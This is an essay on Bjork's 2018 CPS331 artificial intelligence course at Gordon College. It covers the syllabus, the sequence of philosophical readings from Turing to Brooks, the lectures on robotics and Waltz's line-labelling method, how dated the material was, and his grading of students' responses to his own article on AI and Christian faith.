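In the fall of 2018, Bjork taught CPS331, Gordon College's course on AI. In the syllabus, *CPS331*, Bjork (2018) told students that they could only "survey some high points" of the field in fourteen weeks. The main units covered knowledge representation (how a program stores what it knows), search (how it looks for a solution among many possibilities), communication and learning. Students also programmed in PROLOG, a language based on logic.

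The prerequisites were a philosophy course and a natural science course. Gordon College's undated course page, *CPS 331*, also lists theology. Neither list includes a computer science course, even though students had to write programs. Homework counted for 30 percent of the grade, exams for 35, and two projects for 10. One project was about ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist, and the other was about expert systems, which apply rules collected from human specialists.

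It is not clear when Bjork first taught the course, or whether he had done so before his article on AI and the soul appeared in 2008. The age of the materials suggests that he had developed the course over many years, though he could have chosen old books for a new one. The textbook, Alison Cawsey's *The Essence of Artificial Intelligence*, came out in 1998, and the book he put on reserve in the library dated from 1986. In the 2008 article he also quoted a 2005 edition of an undergraduate AI textbook. This may mean he was already teaching the subject, but he could have read the textbook without teaching from it.

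### The opening lecture

Bjork began the course with an exercise on the word "intelligent". In his lectures he repeated a remark by the textbook writer George Luger, which he had also quoted in 2008, that AI is a field "whose major goals include its own definition". He then contrasted weak AI with strong AI and told the class that no one knew how to achieve strong AI. He had held much the same view in 2008, when he wrote that no existing system came close to the intelligence of *Star Trek*'s Commander Data.

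He closed the lecture with Psalm 8, which he had also used in the article when discussing human worth. Students therefore encountered the religious question on the first day, more than three months before the class was due to discuss it directly.

### Seven readings

Bjork set aside class time for seven readings in the philosophical part of the course and usually scheduled each one alongside the technique it concerned.

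Alan Turing's 1950 paper came first, in the same class as ELIZA. Turing opened with the question "Can machines think?" In a passage reproduced in RPI's *The Turing Test*, he wrote that answering it by looking at how people use the words would amount to an opinion poll. He replaced the question with a test of whether a machine could pass for a human in written conversation. ELIZA suited the paper well because it could keep up a conversation of sorts by rearranging its user's own words.

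A week later the class discussed Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's 1976 lecture, the classic statement of symbolic AI. They held that "intelligence resides in physical symbol systems", a line that Trinity College's *CPSC 352 -- Artificial Intelligence* quotes at greater length. A physical symbol system is a machine or a brain that creates and changes patterns, which can stand for other things. Newell and Simon added that such systems solve problems by search, generating possible solutions and testing them. The first half of Bjork's course followed these two claims closely, with a unit on representing knowledge, mostly in symbols, and then one on search.

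On October 1, one class after the lecture on expert systems, students discussed a chapter by the brothers Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus. The Dreyfuses argued that beginners follow rules but experts act mostly on intuition gained from experience. If they were right, a program built from an expert's rules would capture only what the expert had needed as a beginner.

John Searle's article followed on October 24, during the classes on natural language. Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with English rules for answering Chinese symbols with other Chinese symbols. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* explains, people outside the room cannot tell the answers from those of a Chinese speaker, yet the person inside understands none of the Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. According to the Stanford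 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, Searle was arguing against the view that mental states depend on their causal roles and not on the material that plays those roles. He went further than the Dreyfuses, who doubted that rules could match an expert's performance, by arguing that a program could match human performance and still not understand.

The last two outside readings offered alternatives. David Fogel, in the opening chapter of a 2002 book about a checkers program, argued that machines could become intelligent by evolving and adapting as living things do, without people supplying the knowledge. The class discussed this chapter at the start of the unit on learning. Rodney Brooks, in "Elephants Don't Play Chess", argued that intelligence has to be grounded in a body's interaction with the physical world. Bjork's own article came last, on December 10, in a session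 on AI and Christian faith.

Bjork evidently ordered the readings to suit the argument, since he assigned Searle's 1980 article after the Dreyfuses' 1986 chapter and Fogel's 2002 chapter before Brooks's 1990 paper. The course moved from symbolic AI through its critics to methods inspired by biology, and the 2008 article had taken a similar path. A student who did all the reading would have known why Bjork was dissatisfied with symbolic AI before reaching his article.

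### What Bjork taught about Brooks

In his lecture notes on robots (*CPS331 Lecture*, Gordon College, 2018), Bjork called robotics more a sister discipline of AI than a branch of it. A robot has problems that a chess program does not. Its sensors detect only part of its surroundings, which may change while it is deciding what to do. Its motors are imprecise, and their performance varies with the terrain and the battery's state, so the robot often has to check whether an action had the intended effect.

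Bjork had four students act out a robot. One played the eyes, one the brain and two the hands, and everyone except the eyes wore a blindfold. The brain had to complete a simple task with stackable objects. It could ask the eyes what they saw, but the eyes could only describe the scene, not suggest what to do. The brain then gave the hands instructions such as "move hand forward 3 inches".

The exercise led into the centralized design that robot builders had traditionally used, in which a robot senses the world, builds a model of it, plans and then acts. Each function is a separate part of the program. Engineers must build at least some of every part before the robot can do anything, and improving one part may force changes in the others. Shakey, the first autonomous mobile robot, worked this way. The research institute SRI developed it in the late 1960s and early 1970s, and the project also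 produced A*, a widely used search method.

Brooks divided the work by levels of competence instead. In his subsumption architecture, the lowest level is a complete behavior that works without the others. In a simple robot, for example, the lowest level might avoid obstacles, and the next might make the robot wander. Engineers can add a higher level without altering those below it. Bjork showed videos of Brooks's robots and pointed out that the Roomba vacuum cleaner used this architecture.

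Bjork was more neutral about Brooks in class than in the 2008 article, where he preferred Brooks's approach over symbolic AI on biblical grounds. In the lecture he told students that the centralized design was still in wide use and showed them the finals of a robotics competition as an example. His discussion notes list questions without answers. He asked what Brooks thought was wrong with classical AI, what he proposed instead, and what he meant by writing that the world is its own best model. Three times Bjork followed up with "Do you agree or disagree? Why?"

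### How current the course was

Much of the course was dated by 2018. The textbook was twenty years old, and the newest of the seven readings was Bjork's article, then ten years old. Logic and PROLOG took up five class meetings, while deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, had one, after two full meetings and part of a third on neural networks in general. Deep learning was also one of six topics that student teams could choose to teach the class, but Bjork planned to include only the four most popular, so that presentation may not have taken place.

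His notes were also out of date in at least one place, where they listed identifying the animal in a picture as something no one had yet automated. Image classifiers could already do it. His 2008 remark about telling a dog from a cat was more accurate because it concerned only symbolic methods.

In his notes on vision, also titled *CPS331 Lecture* (2018) and last revised that October, Bjork told students that deep learning had been more successful at many visual tasks, such as recognizing faces. He then wrote, "Nonetheless, we will spend some time on the symbolic approach today."

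Most of that lecture concerned a method that David Waltz had developed for interpreting line drawings of solid objects. In the simplified version that Bjork taught, a line can be a convex edge, a concave edge, or a boundary with the object on one side or the other, which makes four possible labels. A drawing with ten lines therefore has more than a million combinations of labels, and one with twenty lines has more than a trillion. Waltz's method avoids trying them all by using two facts about solid objects:

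- Only certain combinations of labels are physically possible where lines meet.
- A line must have the same label at both ends.

The program first labels the outline of the drawing as a boundary. This rules out some labels for the lines that touch the outline, which in turn rules out labels for their neighbors, and so on toward the middle. In Bjork's example, the method labeled most of the drawing but could not determine whether an area in the center was a solid bottom or a hole. He told students that the ambiguity was real and that shading would be needed to resolve it.

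The lecture also taught constraint propagation, a general technique that computer scientists first used on this vision problem and that is useful in many kinds of search. Bjork told the class that when he took up Sudoku, he realized he already knew a way to solve the puzzles. The example is still a good introduction to search, but its account of computer vision was mostly of historical interest by 2018.

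He also tentatively suggested that vision is difficult for digital computers because they work through steps in sequence, while people take in a scene all at once. He noted that English speakers use "see" to mean "understand", and he wondered whether the trouble with vision was related to Searle's distinction between manipulating symbols and understanding them. Deep learning weakens the first suggestion, because it recognized faces well on digital computers. It does not affect Searle's point, because Searle never denied that a program could give the right answers.

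In the syllabus, Bjork promised students key principles and "historically-significant applications", along with enough background to judge work in AI critically. He did not promise the latest methods. The older material suited that aim, and the philosophical readings had aged better than the textbook. But one class was too little for the approach he himself credited with better results.

### Grading responses to his own article

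Students wrote a response paper of two or three pages on each reading. They had to summarize the author's thesis and then respond to it personally, drawing on the earlier readings. The papers and discussions together made up 20 percent of the course grade, with 2 percent for the first reading and 3 percent for each of the others. Bjork warned against "reacting without understanding", repeating an author's ideas without thinking about them, and seizing on a minor detail instead of the main point.

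The same rules applied to his own article, so students had to criticize an argument by the person who would grade their criticism, nine days before the final exam. This was awkward, though the stakes were small. The syllabus did not require them to agree with him, and a well-argued objection would have met all his stated requirements. No graded papers are available to show whether students who disagreed did as well as those who agreed.

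The earlier readings gave students good material for objecting to Bjork's article. Searle was probably the most useful, because the article does not discuss him. A student could accept Bjork's conclusion about theology and still use Searle to argue that no computer program would ever be a person.

Students who disagreed with Bjork's theology had less help from the readings. Turing stated the Theological Objection only to reject it, and Bjork did not assign Dembski or any other Christian author who thought strong AI conflicted with the faith. One such reading would have given the class a published argument against Bjork's view on the question that mattered most to him.

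Bjork posted notes for 24 lectures on the course website, ending with robots. There are none for the last two sessions on AI, so what he said in them is unknown. The topic on December 7 was strong AI, and on December 10 the class was to discuss AI and Christian faith. He may have relied on discussion or on his article. He assigned the article ten years after its publication as the only reading for the session on faith, so he probably still held its main conclusions.
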